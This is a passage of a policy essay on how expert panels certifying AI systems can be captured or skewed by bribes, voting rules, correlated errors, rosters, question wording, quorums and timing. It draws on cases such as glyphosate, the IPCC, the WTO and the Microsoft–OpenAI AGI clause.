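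Dal Bó suggests two defences for committees that do not want a permanent unanimity rule. The first is a supermajority combined with some members who cannot be bought. If three of 15 members oppose a system and will not sell their votes, a threshold of 12 requires every other member's vote, so the developer has to pay each of them in full. The second is to let members switch to unanimity by secret vote after they have heard the offers. The developer can then no longer capture the committee for free, but if the switch needs everyone's consent, the developer can stop it by fully compensating one member. If any member can trigger the switch alone, every member has a veto. Both defences protect only against a forced pass, and a move to unanimity makes a false block easier.

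### Secret or open ballots

Pivotal bribes work only if the buyer knows how each member voted. Under a secret ballot, the buyer can base payment only on the panel's overall decision, so they must fully compensate enough members to carry the vote. For the three neighbours, this raises the cost from three cents to just over $20,000.

Secrecy also hides a bad vote from the public. A member who would lose a seat or a reputation by openly voting for a harmful proposal will want compensation for that loss too. In Dal Bó's three-member model, let D be what each member loses from a bad decision and V what each loses from public blame. Buying the committee costs at least 2(D + V) under a secret ballot, and at least the lesser of 2(D + V) and 3V under an open one. The secret-ballot figure assumes that the public replaces every member when it cannot tell who supported a bad proposal.

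With D at $10,000, the formulas give these costs:

| Loss from public blame (V) | Cost of capture, secret ballot | Cost of capture, open ballot |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $22,000 | $3,000 |
| $30,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |

Secrecy makes the committee much more expensive to buy when blame is weak. When blame is strong, buying the committee costs just as much under an open ballot, which also lets the public remove only the members who voted badly. Dal Bó concludes that votes should stay secret unless public pressure on individual members is strong and well informed. He thinks this may explain why the European Central Bank, whose board members might favour their own countries, voted in secret while the Bank of England and the US Federal Reserve published members' votes.

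Public pressure on an AI panel could easily be strong and badly informed. Outsiders may need years to discover that a vote was wrong, and in the meantime a campaign could punish members for a correct but unpopular vote. This is a reason to use secret ballots, but they would have hidden the link between financial ties and votes on the FDA's committees.

Secrecy is also imperfect on a small panel, because a count of 15 to 0 reveals how everyone voted. Under unanimity, a published verdict that clears a dangerous system exposes every member who voted for it, while a captured member who casts the only vote against a safe one stays anonymous. A panel could keep its votes secret at first and publish the names after five years. Someone buying votes could wait until then to pay, but fewer members would trust a promise of payment so far off.

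### Clearing a system against one's own doubts

Unanimity can also fail when nobody is corrupt. In a 1998 paper on juries, *Convicting the Innocent*, Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued that requiring a unanimous verdict can make jurors more willing to convict against their own impression of the evidence. The same reasoning applies to a panel that must be unanimous to declare a system safe.

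Suppose each of 15 members studies the system separately and reaches the right answer 80% of the time. Suppose also that safe and dangerous systems are equally common, and that every member wants to clear a system only if it is at least 90% likely to be safe. One member finds signs of danger. Her vote matters only if the other 14 all vote to clear, since otherwise someone else blocks the system. If they vote honestly, all 14 have found it safe. Fourteen favourable findings against one unfavourable finding put the odds that the system is safe at 4¹³, or about 67 million, to 1. She should therefore assume she is mistaken and vote to clear it.

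But the other members can reason the same way, and if they all ignored their doubts, their votes would tell her nothing. Game theorists look for an *equilibrium*, a pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by acting differently. In this example, it is for members who find signs of danger to vote for clearance anyway about 65% of the time. The results compare badly with those of a panel that needs only nine votes:

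| Rule and behaviour | Dangerous systems cleared | Safe systems blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, honest votes | Almost none | 96% |
| Unanimity, strategic votes | 0.7% | 66% |
| Nine votes of 15, honest votes | 0.08% | 1.8% |

Under the nine-vote rule, honest voting is an equilibrium. Strategic voting under unanimity clears about nine times as many dangerous systems and still blocks most of the safe ones. Adding members does not solve the problem, because in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model the chance of convicting an innocent person stays above zero no matter how large the jury is.

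The argument's weakness is that these members never talk to each other. Coughlan (1997), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, added limited discussion to the model and, separately, the possibility of a mistrial. With either addition, he found general conditions under which honest voting is an equilibrium and unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule.

He modelled discussion as a straw poll before the binding vote. In the example above, all 15 members would report what they had found. If nine or more reports were favourable, the system would be at least 90% likely to be safe, so everyone would vote to clear it. Otherwise, everyone would vote against it. A panel that required unanimity would therefore make the same few errors as one that required nine votes.

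Coughlan's result on discussion depends on members wanting the same thing. *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2005) describes a three-member jury whose members disagree about how much evidence is enough. In AI safety terms, a cautious member would clear a system only if all three had found it safe, while a lenient one would clear it if at least one had. Each member knows only their own standard.

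Under unanimity, a lenient member who has found signs of danger can safely lie and report that the system looked fine. If her report persuades cautious colleagues whose own findings were favourable, she gets the clearance she wants. If the others turn out to have found danger too, she can still veto the system. Under majority rule, lying is risky, because two lenient colleagues who had both found danger might believe her and clear a system that none of the three would want cleared. If findings are right 80% of the time, the paper's formula implies that she should tell the truth as long as each colleague has no more than about a 64% chance of being cautious.

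Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove more generally that unanimity supports full honesty in discussion only if everyone knows that all members share the same preferences. They also conclude that making members declare their biases before a discussion can discourage them from sharing what they know, so a panel that publishes its members' conflicts of interest may learn less from them. But in their model members cannot verify each other's reports, whereas members of an AI panel could ask each other for test logs. When members can prove what they found, unanimity may encourage more openness than other rules do.

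*Deliberative voting*, by Dino Gerardi and Leeat Yariv, shows that after free discussion, every threshold allows the same set of equilibrium outcomes, except those that require unanimity for one verdict or the other. If everyone plans to vote the same way after the discussion, no single member can change the result by voting differently, whether the rule requires eight votes or 12. The theorem covers possible outcomes, so it does not imply that real panels would decide alike under each rule. Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity did not seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought.

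Discussion lets a captured member influence more than one vote. Suppose eight members of the panel of 15 have found the system safe and seven have found it dangerous, so an honest straw poll would lead everyone to vote against it. If one of the seven works for the developer and reports a favourable finding, the poll shows nine in favour and the whole panel clears the system. The developer has forced a unanimous verdict by capturing one member instead of 15. An opponent could block clearance in the same way, by using a captured member to turn nine favourable reports into eight. Asking members to file their findings and supporting evidence before the discussion would make such lies easier to catch.

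### Why fifteen votes may be worth fewer

A shared funder can capture several members together. Suppose that three panel members come from each of five laboratories, and that each laboratory has a 10% chance of depending on a funder who controls all three of its members. The panel still has 1.5 captured members on average, as it did when the lottery drew individuals from a pool that was 10% captured. But the chances of a certain block change a great deal:

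| Rule | Members captured one at a time | Members captured in threes |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 79% | 41% |
| Four-fifths | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| Two-thirds | 0.2% | 8.1% |
| Majority | 0.003% | 0.9% |

Fewer panels include a captured member, which lowers the risk of a block under unanimity. The risk rises under the other rules, and a block under the two-thirds rule becomes about 36 times as likely. Someone who only counted members would see no difference between the two panels.

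Shared training can have a similar effect with no captured members. If 15 members are each right 80% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, a majority of them will be wrong about 0.4% of the time. If they all learned the same test, and it misses the real fault in one case out of ten, the majority would be wrong about 10% of the time, even though each member could still be right 80% of the time overall. Adding a hundred members with the same training would hardly help. Selective funding could create such a blind spot, as in Holman and Bruner's model of drug research.

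A standard formula from statistics gives a rough idea of how many independent votes a panel is worth:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r is the correlation between any two members' errors, which is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same ones. With r at 0.2, a panel of 15 is equivalent to about four independent votes, and even a panel of 150 is equivalent to fewer than five. Nobody seems to have measured r for AI experts. A regulator could estimate it by testing prospective members with planted faults and checking whether they miss the same ones.

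Unanimity can be weak evidence if someone may control the whole panel. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* builds a model around a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, that acquitted the accused in a capital case if the judges voted unanimously to convict. The judges of a captured court all vote the way whoever controls it wants, so a dissenting vote suggests that the judges were free to disagree.

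Suppose there is a 1% chance that a developer controls every member of the panel of 15 and will make them clear any system, and that free members are right 80% of the time. Under Dewan's formula, a 9 to 6 vote for clearance multiplies the odds that the system is safe by 64. A 15 to 0 vote multiplies them by only about 4.5, because a controlled panel would vote that way even if the system were unsafe. In an easier case, where free members are right 99% of the time, a unanimous vote would multiply the odds by about 86.

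An AI panel should not copy the Sanhedrin's rule, because the panel would then reject a safe system whenever the evidence was clear enough to convince every member. Dewan also limits the rule to cases where someone capturing the panel wants a guaranteed verdict and would find it hard to stage a believable dissent, and notes that it does not suit capture through a standing majority. A developer that controlled 15 members could probably avoid unanimity by telling one of them to vote no. A more useful rule would have a few outsiders with different funders and training re-examine the evidence after any unanimous vote, whether to clear the system or reject it.

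## How rosters, quorums and defaults can decide a verdict before the vote

A panel of honest experts can still reach a distorted verdict, so an interested party may not need to capture any of them. Before they vote, somebody decides who sits on the panel, what question it answers, how many members must attend and when they meet.

### Three groups of experts

Suppose that 60 experts are qualified to judge an AI system: 20 company researchers, 20 academics and 20 safety specialists, whose job is to look for dangerous faults. Suppose also that 80% of the company researchers, 55% of the academics and 30% of the safety specialists think the system is safe enough for its stated use.

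| Roster | Members who say it is safe | Share | Majority rule | Two-thirds rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three groups | 33 of 60 | 55% | Cleared | Not cleared |
| Without safety specialists | 27 of 40 | 67.5% | Cleared | Cleared |
| Without company researchers | 17 of 40 | 42.5% | Not cleared | Not cleared |
| Without academics | 22 of 40 | 55% | Cleared | Not cleared |

A developer wins under a two-thirds rule, with exactly the votes it needs, by keeping the specialists off the panel, while an opponent wins under a majority rule by keeping the company researchers off it.

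Each exclusion has a respectable argument behind it. Many safety specialists chose their career because they already thought AI was dangerous, some depend on donors who agree, and few have built a leading model. But they are the people most likely to know where to look for faults. Company researchers often own shares that would lose value after a bad verdict, and the Institute of Medicine kept industry scientists off its tobacco panel for a similar reason. Yet company researchers may be the only people who know how the developer trained the system. Academics often lack access to the newest models. Leaving academics out would not change the total here, but it would remove the group with the least obvious stake in the answer.

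A roster can have the same effect. If the organiser gave company researchers 65% of the seats and split the rest equally, about 67% of the panel would favour clearance. A rule that members must have recently trained a large model could produce that mix without naming any group, while looking like a test of competence.

If a panel published its vote by group, readers could work out the result under other rosters. In this case, they would see that the experts disagree. The breakdown might also show that the groups are applying different standards to the same evidence, a difference that more testing would not resolve.

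### Wording the question

Suppose five members of a 15-member panel think the evidence shows that a system is safe, four think it shows that the system is dangerous, and six think it shows neither. Eleven members would vote no on whether there is convincing evidence of danger, and ten would vote no on whether there is convincing evidence of safety. A developer could accurately quote the first vote, and a campaign against the system could accurately quote the second. The 1926 committee on leaded petrol answered the question about danger when it found no good grounds for a ban.

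Splitting a question into separate votes can also change the verdict. Suppose a system counts as safe only if it resists misuse and stays under human control. Five of the 15 members think it meets both conditions, five think it only resists misuse, and five think it only stays under human control. Each condition would pass a separate vote by ten to five, which satisfies a two-thirds rule, but only five members would vote that the system is safe.

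An expert panel's verdict can depend heavily on the question it is asked. Working groups at the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization (WHO), judge whether a substance can cause cancer under some circumstances (a *hazard*), not how likely it is to do so at the doses people usually meet (a *risk*). In March 2015, a group of 17 experts classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans. In May 2016, a joint meeting of WHO and UN food experts found that glyphosate in the diet was unlikely to pose a cancer risk. Both findings could be right, since the first concerns hazard and the second risk. That difference doesn't explain every disagreement, though. The European Food Safety Authority also assessed the hazard, using unpublished industry studies that the cancer agency did not accept, and concluded that there probably was none.

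The agency also limits the answers its experts can give. In 2019 it abolished its category for substances that probably do not cause cancer, which it had used for only one chemical. The most reassuring category left is for substances that the evidence does not allow it to classify. An AI panel would be similarly biased against finding a system safe if its only choices were "dangerous" and "not yet known", and biased towards approval if they were "safe" and "no objection".

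Governments can change what an expert panel tells the public after the experts have finished writing. Scientists write the long reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but governments must approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. The scientists can reject a sentence that contradicts their chapters, but they cannot force governments to accept one. After delegates approved a summary on cutting emissions in Berlin in April 2014, Robert Stavins, an economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained that they had removed almost 75% of his section's text because one government or another disliked it. The full chapter remained public, so anyone could check what the summary left out. This procedure protects better against false statements than against omissions. Ministers who approved an AI panel's summary in the same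 way could remove a warning or a reassurance without writing anything untrue.

### Quorums and empty seats

A *quorum* is the number of members who must be present for a vote to count. Suppose a panel of 15 decides by majority with a quorum of ten, and nine members favour clearance. The other six would lose if they attended and voted no, but if they all stay away, the panel has no quorum and cannot reach a verdict.

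Japan, Iceland and several allies used this tactic at the International Whaling Commission's 2011 meeting in Jersey. They walked out before a vote on a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic, and the chair postponed the vote. They could probably have defeated the sanctuary anyway, since it needed three-quarters of the votes and won only 38 of 59 the next year. Walking out spared them from voting against it publicly.

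Leaving seats empty can stop a body for much longer. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body needs three members to hear an appeal, and every WTO country must consent to each appointment. The United States argued, perhaps with merit, that the body had exceeded its powers, and it blocked new appointments until only one member remained in December 2019. By default, a ruling under appeal does not take effect, so any country that lost a trade dispute could then escape the ruling by appealing to a body unable to meet. The American vaccine committee also lost its quorum, because of a court order.

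An AI panel could count absent members as present if they had received proper notice, and appoint substitutes in advance. This would make it harder for either side to benefit from a member's absence. A low quorum would be a worse solution, because an organiser could then call a meeting when the likely dissenters were away.

### Timing

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards for the UN, spent years arguing over ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner. Its scientific advisers had judged certain residues in meat to be safe. The European Union, China and Russia opposed the proposed residue limits, and European scientists objected that the main study of effects on the human heart had only six volunteers. Meat exporters such as the United States and Brazil wanted the limits because World Trade Organization rules give weight to Codex standards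 when one country challenges another's import ban.

In 2011 a majority of the commission refused to put the limits to a vote. The scientific advice had not changed by July 2012, when the commission adopted them by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions. If one supporter had switched sides, the vote would have tied and the limits would have failed. About 40 member countries cast no ballot, so which delegations had travelled to Rome that week may have mattered more than the experts' advice. Under a two-thirds rule the limits would have failed easily, and each country would have gone on setting its own.

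A deadline can also determine what evidence a panel can use. Aaron Blair, who chaired the glyphosate group, knew of unpublished data from a large study of American pesticide users that showed no clear link with cancer. The cancer agency considers only public evidence, so the group did not use the data. Blair later testified that they would have made the classification of "probably carcinogenic" less likely. The researchers published their results more than two years after the vote.

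The agency has good reason for its rule because outsiders cannot check private data and a company could submit only the favourable part. The delay is not evidence that anyone held back the study to influence the verdict. But someone who knew both the deadline and the unpublished results could have exploited the rule in either direction by asking for an early or late meeting. A panel can reduce this advantage by fixing its calendar in advance and naming the forthcoming studies that would make it reconsider.

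### Moving to a friendlier forum

A party that expects to lose before one body may look for another. After Australia announced in April 2010 that cigarettes would have to come in plain packs, Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong subsidiary and then brought a claim under an investment treaty between Australia and Hong Kong. Tobacco companies lost a separate challenge in Australia's highest court in 2012. In 2015 the treaty tribunal refused to hear Philip Morris's claim, because the company had reorganised to gain access to the treaty when it could already foresee the dispute.

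Anyone who can take a system to several panels has a better chance of getting the verdict they want from at least one. If each panel has a 20% chance of clearing a particular dangerous system, and the panels' mistakes are unrelated, a developer who applies to five has a 67% chance of being cleared by at least one. An opponent of a safe system has the same advantage if one unfavourable verdict anywhere is enough to frighten customers. A public register of every application would show when other panels had reached the opposite verdict.

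### Objecting to individual members

In February 2001 a lobbyist for ExxonMobil sent the White House a memo asking whether the United States could have Robert Watson replaced as chair of the IPCC. Watson had spoken forcefully about the dangers of climate change. In April 2002 governments elected Rajendra Pachauri, whom the United States supported, over Watson by 76 votes to 49. The memo shows that someone working for the oil industry wanted Watson replaced, but not that this caused his defeat, since many developing countries also wanted the chair to come from one of them.

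The IPCC's next major report, in 2007, expressed greater confidence that people were causing warming, so changing the chair had not made its conclusions more convenient for oil companies. The IPCC's chair has to work with hundreds of authors, so removing one person has far more effect on a small panel, such as the one from which the EPA removed Deborah Rice.

### The Microsoft–OpenAI panel

One of the few agreements to give experts a formal decision about advanced AI was a commercial contract. The experts were to decide whether OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), not whether its systems were safe, but the decision had the same weak points as a safety verdict.

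Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the clause from 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies to Microsoft. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. According to a news report that Willison quotes, a 2023 agreement instead defined it as OpenAI systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits. A panel applying the charter's definition would need people who understand both AI and work, while a panel applying the profit test would mostly need accountants.

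In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI the company made. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would last until verification or through 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 regardless of verification.

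OpenAI and Microsoft did not say who would choose the experts. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* noted that they had also published no definition, criteria or names. Only OpenAI could start the process, so it could wait until the evidence looked strong. The Verge's *OpenAI has an AGI problem* observed that OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had a reason to slow the process down.

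The announcement did not mention deadlock either, but the terms imply that Microsoft would have gained from one, because without a verified declaration OpenAI would have kept paying it. For each dollar that OpenAI stopped paying, Microsoft would have recovered only about 27 cents, ignoring tax, through the value of its roughly 27% stake in OpenAI. Microsoft could therefore have benefited if honest experts found the definition too vague to apply, while a panel that read it generously would have helped OpenAI.

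On 27 February 2026 the companies said the definition and the process had not changed. Two months later OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which the payments continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement mentions neither AGI nor a panel. Willison takes this to mean that the clause no longer applies, which seems right for the payments. OpenAI did not say what happened to the separate term on research methods, so the panel may still formally have a role there.

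### "Broad scientific consensus"

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which it defines as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and the public firmly supported development. The statement has 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. It has no legal force and does not specify which scientists count, who would ask them or how much agreement would qualify as broad.

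If a legislature adopted the current wording, disagreement among experts would leave the prohibition in place. That would protect the public if superintelligence is dangerous. But it also means that campaigners who oppose the technology in principle, companies whose existing products it would replace, and any country outside the ban could gain from manufactured doubt. Developers would have a reason to manufacture consensus. In the three-group example, a developer could call 67.5% a broad consensus, and an opponent could cite 42.5% in reply.

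In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* called for consensus that superintelligence "can be done" safely, where the earlier statement has "will be done". Changing that one word would alter the test, because an expert who believed that a safe method existed but expected companies to cut corners could answer yes to the newer version and no to the older one.

Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* describes an argument about this vagueness. Dean Ball, a critic of the statement, said he would have stayed silent if it had opposed superintelligence for ever. He objected to a ban that would last until someone proved safety, because he could not see how existing research would continue under it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, was surprised, because he had assumed the condition was meant as a concession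 to people like Ball. Max Tegmark replied that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour".

A public appeal does not need a statute's precision, as Tegmark says, but a law on child labour has to name an age, which gives employers a reason to lobby over the number. Ball's practical worry is also serious. Scientists may need to experiment on very capable systems before they can agree that such systems are safe, so a ban that covered those experiments could prevent the consensus required to lift it. Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe and would settle for a very low risk. Asking a panel whether the risk is very low is different from asking it whether safety has been proved.

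Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill on 23 September 2026 that leaves out the consensus test. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes a ban with no provision for lifting it when scientists agree. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. A board of AI experts would advise the agency, but the summary does not say who would appoint them. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), developers would need the agency's final approval before releasing a system to the public, so delay would work against them.

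The bill's definition is also much wider than the statement's. It covers systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Experts who agree completely about what a model can do could still disagree about whether the bill bans it.

### Testing the counter-measures

If officials fix the roster, question, quorum and default before any developer applies, nobody can tailor them to a particular system. This protects against both false clearance and false block, but less well in AI than in a courtroom, because the same few developers will keep returning and can predict which rules will suit them. Early rules also go out of date, and they don't bind parties who can rewrite them together, as Microsoft and OpenAI did.

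**Random selection from a fixed pool.** With a lottery, the fight moves to who belongs in the pool. The table uses the three invented groups again and assumes that a lottery draws 15 members from a large pool, ten of whom must vote for clearance:

| Pool | Chance that the panel clears the system |
|---|---|
| All three groups | 26% |
| Without safety specialists | 64% |
| Without company researchers | 5% |

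These are the chances of a false clearance if the system is dangerous. If it is safe, the chance of a false block is 100% minus the chance of clearance, which is 74% even with the full pool. Drawing exactly five members from each group hardly helps, since the panel would still clear the system 24% of the time. A panel of 150 drawn from the full pool would clear it less than 1% of the time. A larger panel therefore gives a more predictable result, but not necessarily a correct one, because the pool itself may be wrong.

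In commercial arbitration, each side often appoints one arbitrator, and those two choose a third. An AI panel could likewise have seven members picked by the developer, seven picked by its critics, and a chair acceptable to both. Neither side could pack the panel alone. But if members always agreed with the side that picked them, the chair would decide every case under a majority rule. Under a two-thirds rule, neither side could reach the ten votes needed, so the default would decide. The US Federal Election Commission has this problem. It has six seats, no party may hold more than three, and most actions need four votes, so the commission often does nothing when the parties disagree.

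Letting each side remove a few members from a random list avoids some of the deadlock. Suppose a lottery draws 21 experts from the full pool, and the developer and its critics each remove three whom they expect to vote against them. The remaining 15 would clear the system about 34% of the time, up from 26%, because removing equal numbers from both sides increases the majority's share. In the pool without company researchers, the same procedure would raise the chance of clearance only from 5% to 6%.

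Opposed parties may also share an interest. Two large developers could each appoint half of a panel and both prefer rules that keep out a smaller rival. Users, and non-users whom the system might harm, would need someone to appoint members for them.

Published reasons and dissents do not stop anyone from choosing a convenient roster or question, but they help outsiders notice. If six members explain that they voted against clearance because the evidence was thin, readers can see that the panel did not find the system dangerous. If the majority says it considered only use with the safeguards on, customers know that the verdict does not cover a version without them. But a published dissent also gives a campaign something to quote, and Koehler's readers overestimated disagreement even when they saw a full count of the votes. If every member also states which finding would change their vote,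 anyone quoting a dissent years later can check whether that finding has since been made.
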